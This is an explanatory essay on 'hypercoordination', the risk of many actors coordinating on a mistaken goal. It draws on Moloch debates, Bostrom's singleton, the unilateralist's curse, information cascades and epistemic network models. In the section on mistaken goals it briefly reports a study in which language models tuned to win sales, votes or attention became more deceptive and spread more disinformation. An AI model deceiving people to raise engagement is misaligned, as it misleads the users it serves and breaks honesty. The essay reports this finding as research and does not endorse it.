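# Hypercoordination as a risk: when everyone coordinates on a mistaken goal

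## What is hypercoordination, and why would anyone call it a risk?

Hypercoordination is coordination so wide and tight that hardly anyone can act, or test an alternative, outside the common plan. Actors coordinate when they choose their actions in light of one another's, by agreement, convention or command. The usual complaint is that the world has too little coordination. Arms races, overfishing and pollution are textbook cases of coordination failure, in which all the actors end up worse off than they could have been by acting together. The worry about hypercoordination is that many actors might cooperate very well in pursuit of something they would be better off not pursuing, and then find it hard to notice the mistake or to stop.

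An imaginary fishing harbour can illustrate both coordination failure and hypercoordination. Forty boats share one stock of fish. Each skipper goes out earlier, and with a bigger engine, because the others do. Fuel bills rise and the stock shrinks. This is a coordination failure, because every skipper would gladly sign a truce but none can keep one alone. Now suppose they do sign one. All forty boats agree to throw back small fish and keep large ones, inspectors check every catch, and a skipper who cheats loses his berth. The agreement ends the race, but if the large old females lay most of the eggs in this stock, following the rule leaves fewer breeders each year. No boat within reach fishes any other way for comparison, so a skipper who sees his catch fall can blame the weather, seals or secret cheating, and call for stricter inspection, when the fault is in the rule itself.

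### Moloch, and the hope of getting rid of him

The worry is a response to a view that Scott Alexander set out in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), a much-discussed essay on the blog Slate Star Codex. Moloch is an ancient god to whom parents sacrificed children. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and used it for a process that can occur when people compete for something, such as profit, votes or territory. Some competitors gain an advantage by sacrificing something else they value, and the rest must do the same or be driven out. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, they are in the same relative positions as before, but without the thing they gave up. For example, a garment maker who would like to pay his workers more cannot, because his rivals would undercut him, and states in an arms race spend heavily on missiles that sit unused in silos.

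Alexander expects technology to make this worse, since every invention creates new chances for such trades. Spare resources, physical limits, and the need of firms and politicians to please people have so far held the process back, but he thinks all of these restraints will weaken, leaving only coordination. "The opposite of a trap is a garden", he writes, and by the end he wants a superintelligent machine to be the gardener for the whole universe, one that shares human values and can permanently suppress every competitor.

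Alexander describes the choice between central authority and its absence as a trade-off between tyranny and discoordination, with Stalin as the warning. He calls a superintelligence that pursues some arbitrary goal the ultimate trap. He gives far less attention to the more ordinary case of a well-meant plan that is somewhat wrong and that everybody follows. Critics have also questioned whether competition is as destructive as he claims. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that the essay seems to assume people are wholly selfish, and argues that niceness can win if they are 95% selfish instead. If that is right, escaping competition justifies less sacrifice.

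*Don't sleep on Coordination Takeoffs*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the winter of 2023–24, apparently by a user called trevor, is more hopeful about the escape. A coordination takeoff would be a rapid acceleration in people's ability to work together. The post argues that hardly any of the twentieth century's game theorists and economists spent even an hour a week on humanity's coordination problems, so good tools may still be undiscovered. It most favours prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. These markets are an example of what people now call coordination technology, meaning tools, many of them AI-based, that make deals easier to find, agree on, monitor and enforce.

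Two passages in the post are hard to reconcile. One calls the correct policies "fairly obvious" and says the remaining problem is how to get people to pass them. Its example is universal cryonics, the freezing of everyone who dies in the hope of reviving them later, which many readers will not find obvious. The other passage faults the counterculture of the 1960s, and the Enlightenment and the French Revolution before it, for starting out confused about which direction to aim for. If earlier reformers were that wrong about direction, it is fair to wonder why the next ones would be right, and how much harm their mistakes would do once they were much better at getting everyone to go along.

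### A remark in a comment thread

The term comes from a reader's comment on the post, made no later than May 2024. The reader spends most of the comment explaining why they doubt that Moloch explains the world at all. Rulers usually need a social base and have to present their worst acts as necessary evils, and ideals have had real influence on how people govern. At the end, the reader turns to new powers of coordination and argues that shutting Moloch out of the boardroom and the war room would be no panacea, because people can "coordinate on a mistaken goal", and hypercoordination "could even become Moloch 2.0".

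The comment contains no definition of hypercoordination, no mechanism, no example and no estimate of how likely the danger is, so any support for the idea must come from elsewhere.

Other readers in the same thread were divided. One called coordination a tool rather than a goal, and pointed out that nobody would cheer if people got better at coordinating on the violent spread of their religion. This reader first suggested that resistance to coordination might be a public good, since most people would coordinate on stupid things, but then withdrew the claim as too extreme. Neighbours who build a playground together are doing something good, even necessary for a healthy democracy, the reader wrote, and only mass movements are frightening. The revised view is better because it locates the danger in the scale of coordination rather than in coordination itself. Another response to *Don't sleep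 on Coordination Takeoffs* argued the opposite, that acting together is the difficult part and that prediction markets, research and good voting theory have mostly solved the problem of deciding what to do. If that were true, hypercoordination would hardly be a risk.

*Why so much Moloch*, another LessWrong post, also discusses scale. It argues that animals are poor at avoiding destructive competition, but that failures in nature tend to be local. Nature has no counterpart to the Great Leap Forward, the Chinese campaign of 1958 to 1962 that imposed one disastrous economic plan on the whole country. The post also treats the risk of extinction from AI as a coordination failure, so it is hardly an argument for leaving people uncoordinated.

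A good objection to the idea of hypercoordination is that it describes a coordination failure. If everyone keeps to a bad plan, everyone would gain by moving together to a better one, so on this view the cure is more coordination. Alexander's own essay gives an example. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who disobeys a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. Every citizen hates the system, yet it lasts. Alexander says the country lacks a good coordination mechanism, though one could equally say it has a superb one that serves a goal that no citizen has. Either way, the citizens could end the system if they could all agree to stop at the same moment.

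So the objection holds when people already know that the plan is bad, but not in the harbour, where they don't. Forty skippers who believe in the size rule have no reason to call a meeting about dropping it, and a better way of holding meetings would not tell them about the eggs. If hypercoordination adds anything to the familiar list of coordination problems, it is the case where nobody has yet noticed the mistake.

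### Agreement, command and mere sameness

People often say "coordination" when they mean centralised control or unplanned uniformity. The neighbours with their playground coordinate in the plain sense. One digs and another buys the swings, nobody gives orders, and no two of them need to do the same job. Centralised control is coordination by one body that decides for everyone and can enforce its decisions. For example, a control tower assigns every incoming aircraft its own height and heading. The pilots make no agreement with one another, and they all do something different. Uniformity can also arise without a plan. Ten thousand gardeners who have never met may all grow the same variety of tomato because it is the cheapest in the catalogue. None of them considered what the others were growing and no authority told them what to grow, but one blight can still kill every plant.

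The large fish in the harbour would fare just as badly whether the skippers agreed on the size rule, a ministry imposed it, or all forty bought their nets from the region's only maker, whose mesh happens to let small fish through. Each case is a correlated error, a mistake that many actors make together because they share a source, a method or a decision. Skippers can renegotiate an agreement or petition a ministry, but if the nets are the cause, somebody must first notice the problem. However, a skipper with the common net can simply buy a different one. Acting alike is therefore not enough for hypercoordination, which also requires a common plan that is hard to leave.

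*Meditations on Mot*, a dialogue on LessWrong, accuses Alexander of treating "coordinate" as a synonym for "centralize power". The complaint fits his essay's conclusion, with its single gardener, but not its list of institutions that keep people out of traps. That list includes social codes, guilds, friendships and religions, none of which needs a ruler. The dialogue also compares coordination with computer security, where building an effective tool is not enough because somebody may hijack it. Fascist and communist despots both rose by praising cooperation, and fascism takes its name from the *fasces*, a bundle of sticks that is stronger than the sticks apart.

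A reader of that dialogue distinguished two senses of "coordination". The word can describe any pattern in collective behaviour, or it can be a term of praise for behaviour that turned out well. In the descriptive sense, a market coordinates the fish farmers who pollute their shared lake, even though the outcome is a coordination failure. People can coordinate well on something bad only in this descriptive sense.

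The extreme case is called a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to exert effective control over the major features of its domain. A world government is one form, but a singleton could also be a dictatorship, a democratic republic or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code that spread until following it was in everyone's interest, or a set of values on which all advanced cultures happened to converge. A singleton can thus arise through command, agreement or unplanned sameness. It need not be hypercoordinated on the inside, since it might contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. Hypercoordination can also occur without a singleton, within one profession or industry in a world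 of many governments. The two overlap in the main danger Bostrom saw, which is that with a bad singleton "all the eggs are in one basket".

### How a goal can be mistaken

A mistaken goal is one that the people pursuing it would reject if they were better informed or had reflected more. The size rule is mistaken because it rests on a false belief about means. The skippers sensibly want a sea full of fish, but they are wrong about how to get it. Events can expose this sort of mistake, and falling catches are a first sign. However, catches can fall for many reasons, so to identify the cause the skippers need a comparison case, someone who did something different and whose results let the others see whether they were wrong.

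A goal can also go wrong because people pursue a measurable stand-in that differs from the real aim. Suppose the harbour can't count the fish in the sea, so it rewards each boat for the number of small fish it throws back. Crews will soon seek out small fish to throw back, and many of those fish will die. The number on the chart improves while the stock declines, and only someone who looks beyond the chart can see the mistake. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a paper that reports a case of this in AI. Language models tuned to win sales, votes or attention became more deceptive, and on social media a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. A commenter who works as an editor mocked the decimals and asked whether the paper was sound, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Competition can separate a stand-in from the real aim without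 any coordination, but coordination makes it more likely that everyone is watching the same measure.

The hardest case is a wrong value. Suppose the harbour's plan serves only the income of the present boat owners and ignores deckhands and grandchildren. The plan may then pass every test its makers apply, and the catch records won't reveal the mistake. Facts can help a little, as when somebody learns that a creature they had ignored feels pain. But people mostly revise their values because of argument, or because those they left out complain and somebody listens.

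This bears on the claim that deciding what to do is mostly a solved problem. Prediction markets work best for beliefs about how to reach a goal. Even then, a bet on how a rule would affect the sea will never pay out if nobody tries the rule, and a bet on a proxy measure pays out according to the proxy, even if it differs from what we care about. No event can settle a bet about which goals are worth pursuing.

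Calling a group's values wrong doesn't require believing in moral facts, which many philosophers deny. Someone who thinks that morality is a matter of human attitudes can still say that the owners would drop their aim, and see it as an error, if they spent a year as deckhands. This is a claim about what the owners' own attitudes would be under better conditions. But two people who reflect equally long may reach different conclusions, and a group might reflect with great care and still endorse cruelty. Its aim would then not be mistaken in this sense, however much others detested it, though a believer in moral facts could still call it mistaken. Both sides can agree that the owners should be able to change course if they change their minds. Only people who are certain that the present values are right have a reason to disagree.

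### How hard it is to go back

Lock-in is a situation that has become very hard or impossible to change, even once many people want to change it. In mild cases, reversing a plan only costs money. The skippers have bought new nets for the size rule, and any of them can go back by paying for old ones. Lock-in is much worse when people can reverse the plan only by acting together. Each then faces an exit cost, which is what an actor loses by leaving the common plan while the others stay in it. A skipper in the harbour would lose the berth, and a citizen in Alexander's country of electric shocks would lose their life. Either group could end its arrangement at a single meeting.

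The harm may also be irreversible. The fish stock may collapse, and then no vote will bring it back. Or the fish may survive, but people may lose the power to call a meeting. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent all internal challenges.

Penalties for leaving an agreement can both help and harm, which makes it hard to praise or condemn coordination wholesale. The threat of losing a berth ended the race in the harbour, because a truce that any skipper could leave without penalty would have collapsed in its first bad week. But the same threat stops a skipper with honest doubts from fishing differently for one season to see what happens.

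## When is one shared mistake worse than many separate ones?

Suppose ten states each have to adopt a policy on a new problem, and each policy has a 20% chance of being wrong (these numbers are illustrative, not measured). If the states decide separately and their errors are independent, two will be wrong on average. If they decide together, and the joint decision is just as likely to be wrong as a single state's, there is a 20% chance that all ten are wrong and an 80% chance that none are. The average is still two, but the chance that all ten are wrong rises from about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰) to one in five.

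So far this is no reason to avoid coordination. The joint decision also gives an 80% chance that nobody is wrong, compared with 11% for separate decisions. Anyone who cares only about the average number of errors should have no preference between the two.

The economist Sah (1991) got the same result in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* by comparing rulers to investment managers. A fortune split among many independent managers has the same expected future value as a fortune left with one manager from the same pool, but the single manager's results vary more. His examples of the best and worst outcomes under centralised rule were Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Idi Amin's Uganda. He also warned against citing Singapore and South Korea as proof that centralised authority speeds up development, because most developing countries of the period had centralised authority and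 most of them did badly. That record is consistent with centralised authority widening the spread of outcomes without changing the average, but it is equally consistent with centralised authority lowering the average.

### How long the mistake lasts

A shared mistake is worse than separate ones once we count how long each lasts. Suppose a state in error takes 5 years on average to correct itself if it can see a state that chose differently, and that correction takes 50 years if all the states made the same mistake. When the states decide separately, on average two err and can look at the other eight, so the expected loss is 2 × 5 = 10 state-years of bad policy. (The chance that all ten err is too small to matter.) When they decide together, the expected loss is 0.2 × 10 × 50 = 100 state-years.

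Deciding together might reduce the chance of error, since the states can pool what they know. But to break even in this example, it would have to cut that chance tenfold, from 20% to 2% (0.02 × 10 × 50 = 10), which would be hard for a committee to achieve.

However, the break-even point depends heavily on the correction times of 5 and 50 years. If p is the error rate of a single state, and t and T are the correction times with and without a comparison case, a joint decision breaks even at an error rate of p × t/T, regardless of the number of states. If the joint plan took 10 years to correct instead of 50, the states would only need to halve their error rate, which sounds achievable. If a joint body monitored results well enough to correct its mistakes faster than separate states do, it would come out ahead even without better judgement. Disagreements about hypercoordination should therefore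 mostly be about how quickly people can discover and abandon a shared mistake.

The states can avoid most of the extra loss by forming two blocks of five that decide independently. There is a 32% chance that exactly one block is wrong, in which case its five states see the other block's results and recover in 5 years, losing 25 state-years in total. There is a 4% chance that both are wrong, in which case they lose 500. The expected loss is 0.32 × 25 + 0.04 × 500 = 28 state-years, down from 100. The expected loss is also 28 if nine states act together and one stays out. In practice the nine might dismiss the results of one odd country, so an even split is probably better.

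All of these calculations assume that states decide independently, and that assumption is their weak point. If the ten states read the same three studies and hire the same advisers, their decisions are close to being one decision even without a treaty, and the figure of 10 state-years is too optimistic.

A defender of centralised control could also reply that a central authority can always order two blocks to try different policies, whereas separate states can't order themselves to unite. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) found this reply misleading in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. An authority with the right to intervene also has an obligation to do so when circumstances seem to call for it, so it has to keep gathering the information it needs to decide when to act. It would be equivalent to separate decision-makers only if it firmly committed to staying out. For example, a minister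 who has approved an experiment in one province might come under pressure to end it when the early figures look bad.

### When the harm grows faster than the number in error

The gap between 10 and 100 state-years comes entirely from the difference in correction times, which slower detection or greater difficulty in exiting can cause. Even if every mistake lasted equally long, the shared mistake would be worse if harm grew faster than the number of states in error. Without any of these three conditions, coordination changes only the spread of outcomes.

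Suppose the harm is the square of the number of states in error, so that two states in error cause four units of harm and ten cause a hundred. The expected harm is then 5.6 units if the states decide separately and 20 if they decide jointly. Harm might grow like this because the states that got it right can help the ones that didn't. For example, a country whose harvest fails can buy grain from its neighbours, unless their harvests have failed too.

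*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011) notes that a bank lowers its own chance of failing by spreading its investments, but if many banks spread them in similar ways, the chance that several fail together can increase. Economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately with the number of failures, so prudent choices by individual banks may make the whole system more dangerous. In the paper's models, overall measures of risk exposure and diversity largely account for the expected cost of multiple failures. The paper therefore suggests that regulators could reward banks for diversifying differently from one another. *A simulation of the insurance industry* raises a similar concern that insurers with similar portfolios may make matters worse for one another when they have to sell.

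Sah described another version, in which a country falls below a threshold and has difficulty recovering. For example, a large drop in its credit rating can make borrowing expensive for years and halt projects already under way. A centralised society is more likely to fall that far, because its bad outcomes are worse. Sah thought this risk could outweigh even significant economies of scale in central decision-making.

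Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of mistakes. If one oil spill has already killed everything on a beach, a second does little further damage. In the most extreme case, a single mistake does all the possible harm. When harm grows this way, it is better for mistakes to happen all at once, as they do under a joint decision.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that any one of ten actors can do something that would harm everyone, and that each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they coordinate on a single decision with the same error rate, the chance falls to 5%, about one-eighth as high.

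*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named and analysed this problem. In its model, N people each estimate the value of an initiative with some random error. If the initiative is harmful and each person has a chance p of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that at least one of them makes that mistake is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For example, if the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has about a 16% chance of approving the initiative. With only four people, the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50%.

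Nobody in this model is selfish or biased towards action. As the group grows, the average of the estimates gets closer to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to move further above it, and the person with the highest estimate can start the initiative alone.

One remedy, which needs no communication, is for each person to demand more of an initiative before acting, much as a careful bidder at an auction bids less than they think the item is worth. In the model, if true values vary around zero as widely as the errors do, two people should each act only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only when it exceeds 1. Another remedy is to let one person decide for all. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of choosing the tallest person. The decider need not have better judgement than anyone else, since the benefit comes from having one chance of error instead of many. They call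 the general duty to hold back "the principle of conformity". As an example of a group agreeing to hold back, they cite the American microbiologists who in 1974 paused research on recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms, until a conference could settle safety guidelines.

A duty to hold back can't just mean giving everyone a veto. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also has a reverse form, in which any one member of a group can block a good initiative, as each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can. Sah and Stiglitz had earlier compared the errors of rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones in an organisation with two reviewers. Suppose each reviewer independently approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. If either can approve a project alone, the organisation accepts 96% of the good projects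 and 36% of the bad. If both must approve, it accepts 64% of the good and 4% of the bad. Requiring both approvals is better when bad projects are common or very harmful, while requiring only one is better when the main concern is missing good projects.

The main objection to the principle of conformity is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, lists people who did a lot of good by defying those around them, including Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that the principle might not have done well if people had always followed it. They discussed Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access presumably would not have. They replied that we may remember the successes of lone actors better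 than the failures, and that past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right balance.

But some of the heroes on the list were not in the situation that the unilateralist's curse describes, where one person can act for everybody. Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands in one maternity clinic in Vienna. Other clinics would have been unaffected if he had been wrong, and since he was right, they could compare their results with his, though many ignored the comparison for years. His defiance is an argument against hypercoordination, but it is weak evidence about the acts the curse covers. Ellsberg is a better counterexample because nobody could undo his leak.

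Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument but doubted that it matters in most of ordinary life, where institutions already catch such errors. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later stages can detect the dangers. Markets also benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think are worthless, even though most of those ideas do turn out to be worthless. Armstrong thought the curse was a serious concern mainly for rare extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, where there may be no later stage to catch the mistake.

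### Which acts call for a joint decision?

The ten-state model and the unilateralist's curse differ mainly in how many actors must be wrong for a disaster to happen. The table shows the chance of disaster when ten actors decide separately, and its last row shows the chance when they decide jointly.

| Actors who must be wrong | Each wrong 20% of the time | Each wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
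| At least 1 | 89% | 40% |
| At least 2 | 62% | 9% |
| At least 3 | 32% | 1% |
| At least 4 | 12% | 0.1% |
| All 10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 trillion |
| Any of these, with a joint decision | 20% | 5% |

Coordination reduces risk when one actor's mistake is enough to cause disaster for everyone, and increases it when disaster requires every actor to be wrong. Between these extremes, separate decisions can be safer even when fewer than half the actors need to be wrong. With ten actors and a 20% error rate, separate decisions become safer once it takes four actors to cause the disaster. At a 5% error rate, it takes three. If the actors' errors are correlated, the risks of coordinated and separate decisions become more similar.

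Creating mirror bacteria is a clear example of an act that one actor could impose on everyone. The molecules of life can be left- or right-handed, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the forms opposite to those in nature. According to the review *Microbial Primer*, the immune defences of people, animals and plants depend on recognising handed molecules, so mirror bacteria could infect many species with little resistance, and no laboratory containment is perfect. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that early discussion was enthusiastic. In their book *Regenesis*, Ed Regis and George Church suggested that mirror life might be a safe system for experiments because it could not interact with the rest of nature. A well-meaning laboratory that believed this could have gone ahead if it had known how to make mirror bacteria and had the resources. Nobody has yet made a working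 mirror bacterium, and *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years before it might be possible.

The rule favours joint restraint here, and scientists have called for it. But a ban could itself be a shared mistake. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that the discussion has concentrated on the dangers and that there are opportunities too. A ban also removes the most direct comparison case, so if it is wrong, people may be slow to find out. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* quotes the record of a British government expert meeting, which says that many of the risks will remain poorly understood unless somebody creates mirror life. If the ban did prove mistaken, the loss would be some decades of forgone benefits, and governments could then lift it, whereas nobody could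 recall an escaped organism that had spread through soil and sea. The scientists who raised the alarm also allowed for a change of course, saying that nobody should create mirror life unless evidence dispels the concerns.

Earlier cases that look similar can also mislead. Bostrom and colleagues cite the wild rabbits that one landowner, Thomas Austin, brought to Australia in 1859 for hunting, which multiplied and became a plague across the continent. Yet settlers had kept domestic rabbits since 1788, and these had spread only locally, according to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*. Those seventy years of experience would have reassured almost anyone. A vote among landowners might well have approved Austin's rabbits, because a joint decision doesn't correct an error that most of the voters share.

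The disaster in the American maize crop of 1970 depended on many growers having the same weakness. Seed companies had bred hybrids from a Texas line whose plants produce no pollen, which makes hybrid seed cheaper to produce. These hybrids resisted most common diseases, but all were susceptible to the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. *Genetic Diversity, Conservation, and Utilization of Plant Genetic Resources* puts them at more than 90% of the country's maize area. *Digital decision support integrated with diagnostics and precision fungicide application* reports that the epidemic of 1970–71 cut the maize yield by 15% and cost more than a billion dollars at the time. One farmer's choice of a susceptible variety could not have caused losses on that scale without thousands of others planting seed with the same weakness, which let the fungus spread from field to field.

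The rule works for maize, but the case also shows that a shared mistake can do limited harm when it is easy to abandon. Like the skippers with the common net, breeders could switch to something else once they saw the problem. But a visible failure elsewhere did not guarantee a quick response. *Recent advances in the population biology and management* notes that South Africa withdrew the Texas line from its breeding programmes after an outbreak of its own in 1974, four years after the American epidemic began.

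### Solar geoengineering, a mixed case

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to cool it, for instance by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* describes it as cheaper and quicker than removing carbon dioxide from the air, with a wider range of possible outcomes. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty states that could each do it alone. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead and cools the whole planet. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one would is 64%. Armstrong thinks international negotiation makes a lone programme unlikely in practice, which is a reason to value the negotiation.

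So states should decide jointly whether to start spraying. Leaving the decision to each state wouldn't even allow a proper comparison, since they all share one atmosphere. The danger of a shared mistake lies in the rest of the plan. Suppose the states agree on a cooling programme, rely on the same climate model to set the dose, and all cut back their efforts to reduce emissions because the programme seems to be working. If the model is wrong, every state is exposed at once and none has kept cutting emissions. States could agree that nobody sprays alone and still pursue different energy policies, fund rival climate models and disagree in public about the dose. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Independent thinking also improves the joint decision, because ten opinions copied from one source are worth little more than a single opinion.

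It may be hard to build an institution that does the first job without interfering in the rest. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) models an institution whose members influence one another, and finds that harm spreads through the same channels that members use to coordinate. Suppose every member has two colleagues whose combined influence on that member is at least 0.8. This lets the institution direct anyone. But the stronger of the two colleagues must then have an influence of at least 0.4, so an adversary who controls that colleague can put at least that much pressure on the member. The problem would disappear only if the channels for coordination and harm were completely separate. A treaty body that could ground a state's spraying aircraft, but had no say over its power stations or its scientists, would come closer to that than a general climate authority.

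## Do closely connected groups make fewer mistakes?

In the ten-state example, deciding together was better only if it made mistakes much rarer. The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785, gives a reason to expect that it would. Suppose an odd number of people vote between two options, and each has the same better-than-even chance of picking the better one. If their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time.

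Adding an eleventh state to the example prevents tied votes. If each state still has a 20% chance of error, a majority vote goes wrong only when six or more states err, which happens about 1.2% of the time. If the vote binds everyone and a shared mistake takes 50 years to correct, the expected loss is 0.0117 × 11 × 50, or about 6.4 state-years of bad policy. If the states decide separately, 2.2 of them err on average and take 5 years to learn from the others, so the expected loss is 11 state-years. A simple majority vote can therefore achieve the tenfold cut in errors that seemed unrealistic for a committee.

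### How a shared source weakens a vote

Now suppose that, some of the time, every state relies on the same briefing paper, which is itself wrong 20% of the time. The rest of the time they judge independently. The majority will be wrong more often than before, even though each state is as reliable as it was.

| How often all the states follow the paper | Majority of 11 is wrong | Majority of a very large group is wrong |
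|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.2% | almost never |
| 10% of the time | 3.0% | 2% |
| 25% of the time | 5.9% | 5% |
| 50% of the time | 10.6% | 10% |
| Always | 20% | 20% |

Extra voters can cancel out independent errors, but they don't correct an error in the paper. If voters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. A majority of 101 people who are each right 40% of the time is right about 2% of the time.

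The shared paper counts against deciding jointly only if the states are reading it because they decide jointly. If they would have read it anyway, it harms separate decisions just as much, and the vote still does better, though by less. But suppose the paper exists only because the states set up a joint body to write it, and they would otherwise have formed independent opinions. If they follow it one time in ten, the joint decision loses 16.8 state-years on average, against 11 for separate decisions. The two losses are equal when the states follow the paper about 4% of the time. So the jury theorem gives good reason to count the states' votes together, but much less reason to have the states prepare for the vote together.

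### Information cascades

Condorcet's voters decide before they see anyone else's vote, but firms, investors and governments often choose one after another, and each can see what the earlier ones did. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that perfectly rational people in this position can ignore their own evidence and copy those who chose before them, a pattern called an information cascade.

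*Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025), a review of research on how social connections affect belief, uses a bag of red and blue marbles to show how a group can miss evidence its members have. People take turns drawing three marbles in secret and announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag. You are fourth in line and draw two blues and a red, but the three people before you all said red. The first must have drawn at least two reds, so that draw and yours together contain either three of each colour or four reds and two blues. That is already enough for you to say red. The second announcement strengthens the case slightly, and the third adds almost nothing, because that person would have said red anyway. So you say red, everyone after you reasons the same way, and nobody learns about your two blues.

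The eleven states can illustrate how often a cascade ends in the wrong policy. Suppose they choose in turn, each has private evidence that favors the right policy 80% of the time, and each follows its own evidence when that evidence and the earlier choices balance out. If the first two states choose the same policy, the third does best to follow them whatever its own evidence, and so does every state after it. If the first two differ, their choices cancel out and the next two are in the same position as the first two were. Both states in a pair are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04, so the group settles on the wrong policy about 6% of the time (0.04/0.68).

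This error rate is well below the 20% for a state deciding alone, so each state gains by watching the others. But it is five times the error rate of a vote, and a longer queue would barely change it, because the first pair to agree effectively decides for everyone. A cascade also won't last if someone may eventually receive evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of earlier choices.

According to Zollman, laboratory experiments largely confirm the prediction for groups, but individuals follow the theory less closely. Some trust their own marbles when, according to the theory, they should copy others, which helps the people after them by giving them new information. Others don't notice that announcements late in a cascade contain very little information. In one experiment, evidence that should have been strong enough to break a cascade did not always break it.

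Cascades arise because people see one another's choices but not the marbles they drew. If everyone had to show their marbles, the fourth person's two blues would count, and the group would do at least as well as in a vote.

### When everyone hears the same bad news

Showing all the evidence does not fully solve the problem, because people may only collect evidence about the options they choose to try. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers who know how well an old treatment works and must decide whether to switch to a new one. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Only the last two think it is more likely than not to be better, so only they try it.

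The new treatment really is better, but both researchers get slightly disappointing results, which have a 40% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. All four hear both results and revise their estimates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The most hopeful researcher's estimate that the new treatment is better drops from 0.66 to 0.46. Nobody now expects it to be better, so nobody tries it again, and further work on the old treatment can never reveal the mistake. The chance of this happening is 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If the others had not told the most hopeful researcher about the second result, her estimate would have dropped only to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial, giving the group more evidence to compare the treatments.

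Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each simulated scientist starts with a random belief, uses whichever method currently looks better, and learns from their own results and those of their contacts. In the cycle, the sparsest network, scientists sit in a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. The wheel is the same ring, except that one member exchanges results with everybody. In the complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. Zollman ran the simulation 10,000 times for each group size, and the new method was always slightly better. The cycle found the right answer most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network, but the complete network was the fastest and the cycle the slowest.

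Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six scientists. Among the six-scientist networks, the share of possible links present predicted success better than any other common measure, and networks with fewer links did better. Four of the five most reliable networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. After a disappointing round, about four times as many scientists changed method in the complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone else, as in the most reliable one. When only one scientist was still testing the new method, the complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable one to have nobody testing it in the next round.

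When the old method was better, links did not reduce accuracy, because every network eventually reached the right answer. People who wrongly favored the new method kept testing it, and the results corrected their mistake. The danger in this model is that a group gives up on a good new method and stops collecting the evidence that would change its mind.

### How narrow is the effect?

Zollman's simulated scientists face a very hard problem because the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) re-runs the model with other numbers and shows that the advantage of sparse networks soon fades. With six scientists who each run 1,000 trials per round, the cycle beats the complete network by only about 2 percentage points if the new method works 51% of the time. From 53% upwards there is effectively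 no gap.

The reason is that bad luck is less likely to produce a disappointing result as a method's success rate rises. A method that works 50.1% of the time has about a 46% chance of falling short of 500 successes in 1,000 trials. At 51% the chance is about 25%, and at 53% it is under 3%.

More scientists also make the problem easier. With 100 scientists and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network is right 99.12% of the time and the cycle 100%, but the cycle takes 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. jweisber, a blogger who repeated the simulations, also found that the effect shrinks as the problem gets easier. Rosenstock and colleagues also cite a model in which some members push a favoured view whatever the evidence. In that model, the more connected groups do better.

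Rosenstock and colleagues concluded in their 2016 preprint that cutting connections is "a robustly poor recommendation", but they left that phrase out of the published abstract. The phrase seems too strong, because they never found that the complete network did better than the cycle in Zollman's own model, only that it did equally well and was much faster.

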